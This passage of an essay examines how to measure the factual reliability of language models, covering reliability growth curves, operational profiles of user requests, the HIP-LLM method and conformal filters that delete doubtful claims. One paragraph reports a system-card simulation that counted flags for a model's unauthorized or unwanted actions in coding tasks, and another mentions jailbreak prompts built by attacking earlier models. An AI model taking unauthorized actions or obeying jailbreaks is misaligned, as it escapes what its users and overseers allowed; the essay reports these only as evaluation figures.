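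Finally, growth models depend on detecting failures. A crash is usually obvious, but readers often overlook wrong claims. A growth curve based on user complaints may flatten because users have stopped checking. Automatic graders avoid this problem but add false alarms at a rate that doesn't fall as the service improves. If a grader wrongly fails one good answer in a thousand, the measured failure intensity will level off at about one per thousand answers, however few real failures remain.

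Of the four models, Goel–Okumoto and Jelinski–Moranda seem the worst choices for AI answers because they assume that all faults cause failures equally often. Users ask some questions millions of times and others hardly ever, so the errors probably differ in frequency at least as much as the faults in Adams's study. Musa and Ackerman recommend the logarithmic model for such uneven use, but it too works only if someone is fixing faults and the test requests resemble those in actual use.

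### Repairing the service around a model

Growth curves are more likely to fit failures caused by something outside the model's weights. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines failures in a working service that uses a language model as an agent. In all four of its documented cases of fabrication, the service had put misleading material into the model's context, the text it processes before replying. This material included error logs that had ended up in a cache and old alert messages left in the chat history. The paper argues that the model then continued the text fluently, as it was trained to do.

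This explanation may understate the model's role, since a better model might recognize error logs correctly. But the causes resemble ordinary software faults. Engineers can find the step that lets error logs into the cache, change it, and expect the change to last. The paper's remedies are of this kind, such as removing alerts before assembling the context and labeling each source's credibility.

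In such a service, repairs would reduce one group of failures while errors from the model itself continued at a constant rate. If the model causes *c* failures per thousand answers, a simple growth curve for the whole service is

> m(*t*) = *ct* + *a*(1 − e<sup>−*bt*</sup>)

If we add *c* = 0.5 to the worked example, the chance of no failure in the next thousand answers after the first 100,000 is 46% instead of 76%. Even if the engineers remove every fault in the rest of the service, the chance can't rise above e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%. An engineer who fits the ordinary Goel–Okumoto curve will miss this limit, because that curve always approaches perfect reliability.

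Four incidents are far too few to fit any of these curves. A team that wanted to try would need to record how many answers the service gave between failures, sort the failures by cause, and start again whenever the provider updated the model, because *c* might have changed. It should also check the method as engineers do for other software, by predicting each new failure from the earlier ones and comparing the prediction with what happened. Even if the predictions are poor, the team can use the failure log to decide what to repair.

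### Claims as units of use

We can also apply the mathematics of failure intensity to a single answer by treating each claim as one unit of use. The claim's position in the answer takes the place of time. Let *h*(*k*) be the chance that claim *k* is wrong, and let H(*n*) be the sum of these chances over the first *n* claims, which is the expected number of errors so far. If errors are independent and rare,

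> P(no error in the first *n* claims) ≈ e<sup>−H(*n*)</sup>

If the error rate *p* is constant, H(*n*) = *np*, which gives the familiar approximation e<sup>−*np*</sup>. But *h*(*k*) can also vary, which is useful because later parts of a long answer can be less accurate than the beginning.

Suppose the first 20 claims each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the next 30 each have a 2% chance. Then H(20) = 0.2 and H(50) = 0.8, so the first 20 claims are error-free in 82% of answers and all 50 in 45%. The chance that the additional 30 claims contain no error is

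> exp(−[H(50) − H(20)]) = e<sup>−0.6</sup> = 55%

This has the same form as the growth models' reliability formula, but *n* measures the length of one answer, while *t* measured how long engineers had been testing and fixing the service. Nobody repairs the model between claims, so there is no reason to expect *h*(*k*) to fall. The claim count returns to zero with every new answer, which makes *h*(*k*) easier to estimate than a growth curve. A test of a thousand answers gives a thousand observations of the first claim, whereas a program goes through its debugging only once.

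Clustering of errors can look much like reliability growth within an answer. In the beta-binomial model, the longer an answer has gone without an error, the more likely its next claim is to be right, even though the language model isn't becoming more accurate as it writes.

The resemblance to a growth model is even mathematically exact in one case. Suppose each answer has its own constant error intensity and these intensities follow a gamma distribution, as in the clustered model of chip defects. If *h*<sub>0</sub> is the average intensity and *a* is the chip formula's clustering parameter, the intensity of first errors among answers that are still error-free after *n* claims is

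> *h*<sub>0</sub> / (1 + *h*<sub>0</sub>*n*/*a*)

The failure intensity in the Musa–Okumoto model is λ<sub>0</sub>/(1 + λ<sub>0</sub>θ*t*), which is the same curve with θ = 1/*a*. A Musa–Okumoto curve could therefore fit the positions of first errors perfectly even if nobody has fixed any faults. A good fit is evidence that a system is improving only if we also know that somebody is removing its faults.

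### Related work on AI systems

The closest published use of growth models seems to be in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, which reviews eight of them as part of its work on forecasting outages of machine learning services. An outage is much more like an ordinary software failure than a wrong claim is, because the service has plainly stopped working and engineers usually repair something in response.

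Researchers who apply software reliability to language model output have mostly used methods other than growth models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure. They estimate it with Bayesian statistics, starting from a range of prior beliefs about the failure rate and updating them with test results. This gives a range of estimates, which is wider when the prior beliefs differ more or the data are scarce.

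This approach avoids most of the difficulties with growth models because it doesn't require fixing faults between tests. But it assumes that tasks are independent and that each one starts in a new chat with no memory of the others. For conversations where that assumption fails, *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model, in which the chance of failure depends on an unobserved state that can change from one step to the next.

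## How does the mix of questions change the reliability figure?

A language model's answer-level failure rate depends on the mix of requests a user sends, because the model fails more often on some kinds of request than on others. In the example below, the same model fails on 5% of one lawyer's requests and 16% of another's. Software engineers handle this by testing a program on requests in the same proportions as its users send them. Few published factuality scores come from tests like that, so readers need to know how closely the test questions resemble their own.

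### Musa's operational profile

The standard method, which John Musa described in 1993, is to list the kinds of request a system receives, estimate how often each occurs, and test each kind in proportion to its frequency. The list with its probabilities is called the *operational profile*. Musa's 1999 slides give part of the profile for a telephone service called Fone Follower, in which fax calls make up 15% of operations. An operation is a major task that returns control to the system when it is complete, according to StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. For a chatbot, the natural equivalent is one request with its answer, or a whole conversation if the messages depend on each other.

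If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of requests that are of kind *i*, and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of those requests that fail, then

> P(failure) = sum over *i* of *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose two lawyers use the same model for three kinds of work:

| Kind of request | Answers that fail | Share of A's requests | Share of B's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a document | 2% | 60% | 20% |
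| Draft a letter | 4% | 30% | 20% |
| Find precedents | 25% | 10% | 60% |
| **All requests** | | **4.9% fail** | **16.2% fail** |

A benchmark with equal numbers of each kind would give a failure rate of 10.3%, which is wrong for both lawyers.

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, recommends choosing test cases at random with the same probabilities as in actual use. The share of tests that fail is then a direct estimate of the failure rate in use. The report mentions a timing fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch and had a more than 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on each mission. At that rate, 300 realistic test runs would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it.

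### Can hard tests measure ordinary reliability?

A tester looking for faults has good reason to depart from the profile and concentrate on difficult or suspicious cases. Xingyu Zhao compares this with a driving lesson, where the instructor repeats the maneuvers the learner does badly. A driving examiner instead decides whether the learner is ready for ordinary roads. A learner who fails half of the hardest maneuvers in a lesson won't necessarily fail half of the maneuvers in everyday driving, let alone half of all journeys.

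But the same tests can serve both purposes if the evaluator knows how much more often each kind of request appears in the test than in use. The evaluator gives each result a weight equal to the kind's share of actual requests divided by its share of the test. Suppose lawyer A's firm runs 1,000 tests, of which 300 are summaries, 300 are letters and 400 are searches for precedents. Each summary then has a weight of 60/30, or 2, each letter a weight of 1, and each precedent search a weight of 10/40, or 0.25. With the failure rates above, we expect 6, 12 and 100 failures, so the estimated failure rate is

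> (6 × 2 + 12 × 1 + 100 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 4.9%

The next table compares this plan with a proportional test and a more extreme one. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error.

| Summaries / letters / precedents | Failures found | Unweighted failure rate | Reweighted rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 300 / 100 | 49 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.65 points |
| 300 / 300 / 400 | 118 | 11.8% | 4.9% | 0.63 points |
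| 50 / 50 / 900 | 228 | 22.8% | 4.9% | 1.46 points |

The middle plan finds more than twice as many failures as the proportional one, and its estimate is slightly more precise. The extreme plan finds the most failures, but the random error more than doubles because so few of its tests cover summaries and letters, which are 90% of A's work.

As Zhao points out, reweighting needs justified sampling probabilities and can't replace tests of requests that the evaluator left out. The precedent searches in the test must also be typical of those A makes. If the tester picked them because earlier models had got them wrong, 25% is too high an estimate of the failure rate for such searches, and changing the weight of the whole group won't correct it.

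### Whose questions do factuality tests use?

FActScore's biographies and LongFact's prompts don't come from real chatbot use. The questions are public, so anyone can give them to two models and compare the results. But users can't learn from those results how often a model will fail for them unless they ask for biographies or long factual overviews. Reweighting doesn't help much, because these tests contain no summaries, letters or follow-up questions to reweight.

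OpenAI's 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 report error rates on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. If the resemblance is close, these rates are estimates for ChatGPT use as a whole, as measured by OpenAI's grader. They don't estimate the rate for a clinician or a lawyer, whose requests are a small and unusual part of the total. Strigini and Littlewood warn that testers can create a profile of an average user that no actual user resembles. If half of a service's users have a failure rate of 1% and the other half have a rate of 9%, the average is 5%, but no user has that rate.

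For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI instead used ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It measured how often a model made any error in these conversations and how often it repeated the reported error. OpenAI warns in the card that readers should not treat these error rates as rates for ordinary use, which should be much lower.

Testing to find faults in this way is a sensible way to check whether a new model still makes mistakes that bothered users. It can't show how often Astra fails, because nobody knows how much more common hard questions are in this test than in ordinary use. The test also includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported. If readers overlook most errors, as Cecil and Freedman's medical readers did, the reported ones may be unusually obvious or concern subjects that users know well.

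The choice of conversations may bias even the comparison between models. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose two models each fail 5% of ordinary requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of requests that the first model failed, the second would still fail about 5%, while the first would probably fail many more. The card doesn't say which earlier models the reported conversations came from. If many came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test was biased against it.

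OpenAI acknowledges this effect in the same card, for a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. It generated those prompts by attacking earlier models, and says those models' lower scores were therefore expected. The effect may be smaller for factual errors, since the same questions are often hard for different models, but it makes the size of Astra's improvement difficult to interpret.

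Another test in the card comes closer to Musa's method, although it measures unauthorized or otherwise unwanted actions instead of factual errors. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' work with Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the results mainly apply to its internal use, because outside users have different tasks. A company could run a similar simulation with its own past requests and count factual errors.

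### HIP-LLM and a model with uneven scores

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built the operational profile into their statistical method, which they call HIP-LLM. The method has three levels. Individual kinds of task, such as basic Python problems, belong to domains, such as coding, and the domains together make up the model's whole range of use. If θ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the chance of success on task type *j* in domain *i*, the success rates for the domain and the whole model are

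> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = sum over *j* of Ω<sub>*ij*</sub> × θ<sub>*ij*</sub>
>
> *p*<sub>L</sub> = sum over *i* of *W*<sub>*i*</sub> × *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

The weights Ω and *W* make up the operational profile. Ω<sub>*ij*</sub> is the share of domain *i*'s requests that are of type *j*, and *W*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of all requests that fall in domain *i*. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing the next *n* tasks without a failure is *p*<sub>L</sub><sup>*n*</sup>.

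HIP-LLM assumes that success rates within a domain are related, so results on one type of task also inform the estimates for others. The domain has an expected success rate μ and a strength ν, which works like a number of earlier tests. If both were known, the estimate for a task type with *C* successes in *N* tests would be

> (*C* + μν) / (*N* + ν)

Suppose μ is 85% and ν is 50. A task type with 10 successes in 20 tests gets an estimate of 75%, above its own score of 50%, because 20 tests are weak evidence. With 1,000 successes in 2,000 tests, the estimate is 51%. Using evidence from other task types in this way is called *partial pooling*, and it's useful when a profile has many kinds of request and the evaluator can run only a few tests of each.

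In the full method, μ and ν are uncertain, and the evaluator describes prior beliefs about them with ranges instead of single numbers. An expert might say that a model's success rate in a domain is probably between 80% and 90%, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. The evaluator can also treat the profile's weights as uncertain, but the main experiments used fixed weights.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on four models, using two coding benchmarks and two of reading comprehension. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high school exams. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of those from RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Two users with opposite mixes of these questions would therefore have very different experiences with GPT-4o:

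| Mix of questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 83.8% correct | 88.8% correct |
| 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H | 62.3% correct | 85.2% correct |

The difference grows over several questions. GPT-4o would answer five in a row correctly 41% of the time with the first mix, but only 9% of the time with the second. The paper also tested more extreme mixes, with RACE-H making up 10%, 52% or 90% of the questions, and again found large changes for GPT-4o and small ones for Sonnet 4.5.

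The mix can also change which model scores higher. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 88.3% on BoolQ and 85.9% on RACE-H. Sonnet 4.5 therefore has the higher overall score when fewer than about 47% of the questions come from RACE-H, and Haiku does otherwise. The differences are less than two points, but a developer choosing the mix could decide which model came first.

I would not rely on the 55.2% as a measure of GPT-4o's reading ability. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0% on the same benchmark, so something may have gone wrong in the test. The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-4o's rank on RACE-H. Its text places the model second of four by estimated success rate, but its table of scores places it last. The arithmetic still applies to any model whose success rate differs this much between kinds of request.

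The profiles in these experiments were artificial. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues initially set the weights by the size of each benchmark, so RACE-H made up 52% of the reading questions because it was slightly larger. They say this weighting was only a demonstration and would not be suitable for a real service.

A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% gave mixed evidence on how much the correct profile helps. With 100 to 1,000 tests of each kind of task, HIP-LLM's error was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points using benchmark sizes as weights and 0.4 to 1.2 points using the true profile. With ten times as many tests, the error was below 0.1 points using benchmark sizes and 0.6 to 0.8 points using the true profile. The simulation was a weak test of how much the profile matters, because both sets of weights led to similar overall success rates and a wrong profile can do better by chance.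 If success rates on the different kinds of task had differed as much as GPT-4o's two scores, and the mixes had been further apart, the wrong profile would have caused a much larger error, which more tests would not have reduced.

### Does reliability belong to the user?

Xingyu Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argues in the November 2026 paper that reliability is a property of a particular use of a model, not of the model alone. Two people using the same software can have different chances of a failure because one more often sends requests that trigger its faults. They may also disagree about what a failure is, since one may be happy for a model to decline a question it can't answer while the other may need an answer every time.

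A profile that lists only kinds of request can still hide differences between users. People word the same request differently, and Zhao notes that an AI model may answer one wording correctly and another incorrectly. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same result for "17+25" and "17 + 25", but a language model offers no such guarantee. Zhao therefore adds a second set of frequencies for the wordings, formats and attachments with which users make each kind of request. If *k*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the share of requests of kind *i* that have wording *j*, and *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the failure rate for that wording, then

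> P(failure) = sum over *i* of *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × (sum over *j* of *k*<sub>*ij*</sub> × *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>)

Suppose a model fails on 2% of questions written as full sentences and 10% of questions written as a few keywords. Someone who writes full sentences nine times out of ten and keywords otherwise would see a failure rate of 2.8%, while someone who does the reverse would see 9.2%. A benchmark with only full sentences would give 2% for both users.

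A sample of real requests already includes the variation in how users word their questions, so adding that variation again would count it twice. How often users choose each wording matters when a tester writes one standard prompt for each kind of request, as many benchmark designers do. Generating paraphrases automatically only partly solves this problem, since they may change the question's meaning or include wordings that real users never choose.

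Zhao presents this as a research program and has not tested the combined method. The claim that the reliability figure changes with the mix of questions needs little evidence, because it follows from the formula whenever failure rates differ between kinds of request. Reliability still depends on the model, since the model affects the failure rate on each precisely defined kind of request, and the user determines how much weight each rate has.

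If one model has a lower failure rate than another on every kind of request, it is more reliable for every user, whatever their mix of requests. Each user's overall failure rate must also lie between the model's rates on its best and worst kinds of request. Lawyers A and B could therefore get some useful information from a table of failure rates by kind of request, even if its publisher knew nothing about their work. The table would be less useful if each kind included both easy and hard requests, because A's precedent searches might be easier than B's.

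### Practical objections

Operational profiles are often private. Chatbot conversations can contain medical details or business secrets, and providers rarely publish how many requests of each kind they receive. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive data on this, but its categories won't match those of a particular law firm.

A firm can instead build its own profile by sampling and sorting its requests, without showing the text to outsiders. If the firm has only a rough idea of the mix, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. For example, lawyer A may know only that precedent searches make up between 5% and 20% of the work, and that summaries are twice as common as letters. The failure rate is then between 3.8% and 7.1%. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting a single number based on a guess.

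Profiles also change. Strigini and Littlewood note that people often use new systems in ways nobody foresaw, and that adding a feature can change how often people use existing ones. A chatbot's users may also ask harder questions as they learn to trust it, which could raise its failure rate in use even if its failure rate on each kind of question stayed the same.

Evaluators usually respond by continuing to compare the test profile with actual use. When only the frequencies of the request types have changed, they can update the weights and reuse the old test results. If B's precedent searches fall from 60% of requests to 30%, and summaries and letters rise to 35% each, the same three failure rates give a new overall failure rate of 9.6%. New kinds of request, or harder versions of the old ones, need new tests. Strigini and Littlewood also advise customers to specify the intended profile when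 they order software, partly to avoid disputes if the software proves unreliable in a different use. A contract for an AI service could also specify the intended profile.

Small errors in the profile matter more when the target is stricter. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind the tester didn't know about, and the model always fails on such requests. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to a failure rate of 1%. But if the target is one failure in a million requests, the true failure rate is at least 100 times the target.

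A more serious objection is that testing in proportion to use can miss rare requests where a failure causes a large loss. Suppose one in every 1,000 of lawyer A's requests asks for a court deadline. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none. If the model gets 5% of deadlines wrong, these errors add only 0.005 percentage points to the failure rate. But if a wrong deadline causes 1,000 times as much loss as an ordinary failure, deadlines account for about half of A's expected loss.

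The firm should therefore test deadline questions far more often than they occur, report their failure rate separately, and reweight the results when estimating the overall rate. Even then, a low average failure rate doesn't show that a service is safe. Zhao excludes deliberate attacks from the method for a similar reason. An attacker can look for a rare weakness and exploit it repeatedly, whatever ordinary users do.

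The best argument for public benchmarks is that they make comparisons possible. If every company tested models on its own private requests, outsiders couldn't check the results, and a developer could choose a profile that made its model look good. Zhao agrees that benchmarks are valuable for comparing models and tracking progress. Publishing results for each kind of request would keep models comparable and let users apply their own weights. Users should still test some of their own requests, especially if the benchmark's requests in a category look much easier or harder than theirs.

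### Why length belongs in the profile

Users who ask for different amounts of detail can have different failure rates even if they ask about the same subjects. Suppose C usually wants short answers of 10 claims and D usually wants long ones of 50, but each wants the other length one time in ten. With a claim-level error rate of 2%, the share of their answers that are error-free is:

| | C, mostly short answers | D, mostly long answers |
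|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 77% | 41% |
| Clustered errors (ρ = 0.1) | 85% | 72% |

Clustering reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. The real gap could be wider, because the claim-level error rate may also rise with answer length. James Xu Zhao and colleagues found such a rise when they asked GPT-4o for longer biographies.

On the financial requests in *AgenticFinBench*, the share of Kimi K3's answers with a wrong or unverifiable claim ranged from 43% in the group with the shortest answers to 81% in the group with the longest. If a user got 80% of their answers from the shortest group and 20% from the longest, 51% of their answers would contain such a claim. With the proportions reversed, 73% would. The groups may differ in subject and difficulty, so length might not explain the whole difference.

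For the same reason, test prompts that ask for as much detail as possible, as LongFact's do, are a poor guide to everyday use. Answers in OpenAI's GPT-5 test on ChatGPT-like prompts contained about 7.5 claims on average. If the claim-level error rate were the same, fewer answers of that length would contain an error than a LongFact score suggests.

The profile should record the length or level of detail that users request, not the length of the answers they receive, because answer length depends partly on the model. If a developer makes a model more concise, its answers may contain fewer errors, which benefits users as long as the answers still include what they need. An evaluator who reweighted the new answers to match the old lengths would hide this improvement.

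A profile that also accounts for length needs more test requests. Ten kinds of request at three levels of detail make 30 combinations, so a test of 1,000 requests has only about 33 for each. Partial pooling can help, and an evaluator could also combine levels of detail for kinds of request where length makes little difference.

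## Can removing doubtful claims guarantee the rest of an answer?

Removing doubtful claims can guarantee the rest of an answer, but only on average, and it often removes many correct claims too. A method called *conformal factuality* deletes the least certain claims from an answer, so that everything left is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It sets the failure rate for whole answers directly, without estimating the error rate of individual claims, the length of the answer or how errors cluster. The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the ones used to set up the filter.

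### How the filter works

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted the method from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that attaches guarantees to predictions without modeling how errors arise. The user chooses α, the share of answers that may still contain an error after filtering. The evaluator needs a set of *calibration answers*, with every claim labeled right or wrong, and a confidence score for each claim. One of the paper's scores came from asking GPT-4 the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers supported the claim.

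For each calibration answer, the evaluator first finds the lowest threshold that removes every wrong claim. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is the highest score among the answer's wrong claims. Suppose that in the Marie Curie answer from the first section, the false claim about the Physics prize scores 0.62, the true claim about radium and polonium scores 0.55, and the other five score above 0.8. The answer's threshold is then 0.62, and a filter set there would delete the radium and polonium claim along with the false one. An answer with no wrong claims has a threshold of 0.

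With *n* calibration answers, the evaluator sorts the *n* thresholds from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

> *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 99 answers and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest threshold is 0.83, the system deletes from each new answer every claim that scores 0.83 or less. A language model then rewrites the remaining claims as ordinary text, and the guarantee assumes that it adds nothing.

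A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but finding it requires checking the answer's claims. If the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 others, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in their combined ranking. The filter removes all of the new answer's errors if that threshold takes one of the first 90 places, so the probability of success is at least 90%.

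This argument holds whether errors within an answer are independent, clustered or contagious, because each answer contributes only one number to the ranking. The formulas in earlier sections needed the correlation ρ because they calculated an answer's reliability from its claims, whereas conformal factuality treats the whole answer as the unit. It does require the answers to be *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the new answer with any calibration answer would not change the probabilities, so ninety-nine answers from a single conversation would be a poor calibration set for other people's questions.

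The number of calibration answers limits how strict the target can be. With 99 answers, a 99% target uses the largest of the 99 thresholds, and for any stricter target the system would have to delete every claim. A model that already meets the target probably needs no filter. If 94% of its answers are error-free, as OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 with web search, about 93 of the 99 thresholds would be 0, and a filter with a 90% target would delete nothing.

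### How many claims survive

The guarantee holds for any scores, even random ones, but the scores determine how many claims the filter deletes. Suppose an answer has 50 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. A filter with perfect scores could remove only the wrong claims. If the scores were random, it would have to delete about 45 claims for a 90% chance that the remaining five are all correct (0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 90%).

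Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 50 GPT-4 answers by hand in each of three areas. For biographies, the filter raised the share of error-free answers from about 25% to 80% by removing around half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, an improvement of about 15 percentage points required removing a quarter of the claims. A similar improvement on math problems required removing a tenth.

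Later methods try to keep more. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold vary with features of the request and the answer. At α = 0.1, they kept between 24% and 39% of claims, depending on the version. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, compared both earlier methods with their own, called MACI, on answers mostly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the share of claims kept:

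| Answers | Method | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| | Cherian and colleagues | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| | MACI | 71% | 50% | 30% |
| Biographies | Mohri and Hashimoto | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| | Cherian and colleagues | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| | MACI | 43% | 25% | 13% |
| Expert questions | Mohri and Hashimoto | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| | Cherian and colleagues | 18% | 17% | 17% |
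| | MACI | 45% | 15% | 10% |

On the expert questions, the two older methods' results hardly changed with the target. They left about 91% and 85% of answers error-free in all three columns, so both missed the 95% target, and the second also missed the 90% target. MACI's 15% on these questions may be a mistake, since the paper reports 21% or 22% for each of the three subject areas.

MACI combines three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim in an answer is right. It ranks the claims by this probability and keeps adding them as long as the product of their probabilities stays above a threshold. If the estimates are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims. Multiplying the probabilities treats errors as independent, but the guarantee holds even if they aren't, because MACI sets the threshold using calibration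 answers.

The original method kept only 2% of biography claims at the 80% target in this comparison, but about half in Mohri and Hashimoto's own 2024 test. Noh and colleagues attribute the low figure to the method's reliance on a single claim per answer, the highest-scoring wrong one. The method worked the same way in the 2024 test, so different scores or less accurate answers probably explain much of the gap. If a wrong claim gets the highest possible score in more than a fifth of the calibration answers, the 80% threshold rises to the top of the scale and the filter deletes every claim.

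### Empty and misleading answers

An empty answer contains no wrong claims, so it counts as a success. Suppose a filter's target is for 90% of answers to be error-free, and it empties 60 of 100 answers. If 10 of the other 40 contain an error, the filter meets its target, but a quarter of the non-empty answers are wrong. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that strict targets often produced empty answers, even though the models had reference text containing the information they needed. The paper proposes also reporting the share of answers that are not empty, the share of those that are error-free, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question.

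That last measure can fall quickly. If a task needs five pieces of information and a filter keeps half of the correct claims at random, it keeps all five in only 3% of answers. Real filters don't delete at random, and they probably keep well-known facts more often, but they can't add a fact that the model left out.

Removing doubtful claims can leave an answer unhelpful or misleading, as some of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples show. Filtering reduced an answer about the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera to a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine, which is unhelpful but can't mislead anyone. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it needed more information. The filtered version described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, so a reader with another John Estes in mind could easily think it described the right person. In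 a biography of the athlete Sharad Kumar, the filter removed the claim that he had polio but left a remark that he took up his sport "despite his condition".

An automatic grader may miss such gaps. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes, a judge prompted in eight different ways scored between 0.50 and 0.63 (0.5 is chance) at telling notes with omissions from complete ones.

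Deleting individual claims works especially badly for reasoning, because a later step can depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to be correct and coherent. Its method uses a graph of which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if the steps that support it are also kept. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) argues that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by calibrating how the model generates the answer. It reports that this produces more useful answers than filtering, especially when claims depend strongly on each other.

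### Can confidence scores find the wrong claims?

A filter keeps the most text when wrong claims score lower than right ones in the same answer. Amit and colleagues measured how well confidence scores separate the two on SALT, their benchmark of tasks with exact answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When both items came from the same answer, many models had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.7.

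Scores this weak can still satisfy the guarantee if they separate easy answers from hard ones. The filter would then delete most of each hard answer, including correct claims, and leave the easy answers nearly intact. This helps users see which answers to distrust, but it doesn't help them get hard questions answered.

Reasoning makes errors rarer but harder to find. Models that reasoned before answering had 78% higher precision on SALT than otherwise identical models that didn't, but their AUROC was 23% lower. A drop of that size would lower an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.54.

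These results may be too pessimistic for factual claims. An item in SALT can be as small as one letter of a DNA sequence, and confidence scores worked better on whole lines, such as a row of a matrix. The scores also came from the model's own token probabilities or stated confidence, while a filter can use a separate checker with access to sources. Chen and colleagues found that giving the scorer reference text helped the filter keep more correct claims. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement matched or beat much larger general models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

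### A guarantee for the average request

The guarantee applies only to the overall failure rate, and failures can be much more common for some kinds of request than for others. When Noh and colleagues ran the original method on medical questions with an 80% target, it succeeded on 84% of the answers with the lowest risk of false claims but only 73% of those with the highest.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as MACI does. Its success rates for low-, medium- and high-risk medical answers were all 79% or 80%. But each group needs its own calibration answers, and a small group gets a more cautious threshold, which deletes more claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) instead adjusts the threshold to each request.

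Cherian and colleagues also propose varying the guarantee. Their system can lower the target for a difficult answer to keep more of it, and tell the reader the new probability. For a question about shingles, they compare a filter fixed at 90% and a milder one with a stated probability of 63%. Noh and colleagues consider such variable guarantees unsuitable for high-stakes uses. In a test on biographies, the adaptive version kept 26% of claims and left 72% of answers error-free, while MACI kept 28% at a fixed target and left 90% error-free. The lower guarantee therefore did not preserve more claims in that test. The idea still seems reasonable where the alternative is an empty answer, provided that readers see and understand the probability.

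The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A team that calibrates once and keeps the same threshold may have drawn an unusually easy set of answers, which would make the threshold too lenient. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, a fixed threshold's true success rate has a 95% chance of being between about 83% and 95%.

### When new requests differ

The guarantee from conformal factuality can fail if the mix of requests differs from actual use, as with any test, or if the model changes. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using Mohri and Hashimoto's labeled GPT-4 output, then applied them to answers from smaller models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially on math problems. They conclude that calibration must use the same model and scorer that users will have.

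They also replaced between 10% and 50% of the correct claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and the success rate fell sharply. Putting enough false claims into the calibration answers restored it but left many more answers empty. Replacing a quarter of the correct claims in every answer is a drastic change, so this test is more informative about deliberate attacks or a badly failing source than about ordinary drift.

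Reweighting can help when the evaluator knows roughly how the requests have changed. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI mostly on easy medical questions and tested it mostly on hard ones. With an 80% target, it succeeded on 65% to 77% of answers, depending on the risk group. After they resampled the calibration answers to resemble the new requests, the range was 75% to 84%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group each request belongs to when the new mix is unknown. In its language test, both this method and the standard one hit the target on average, but the standard method's results varied more from one mix to another.

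### What the labels count as wrong

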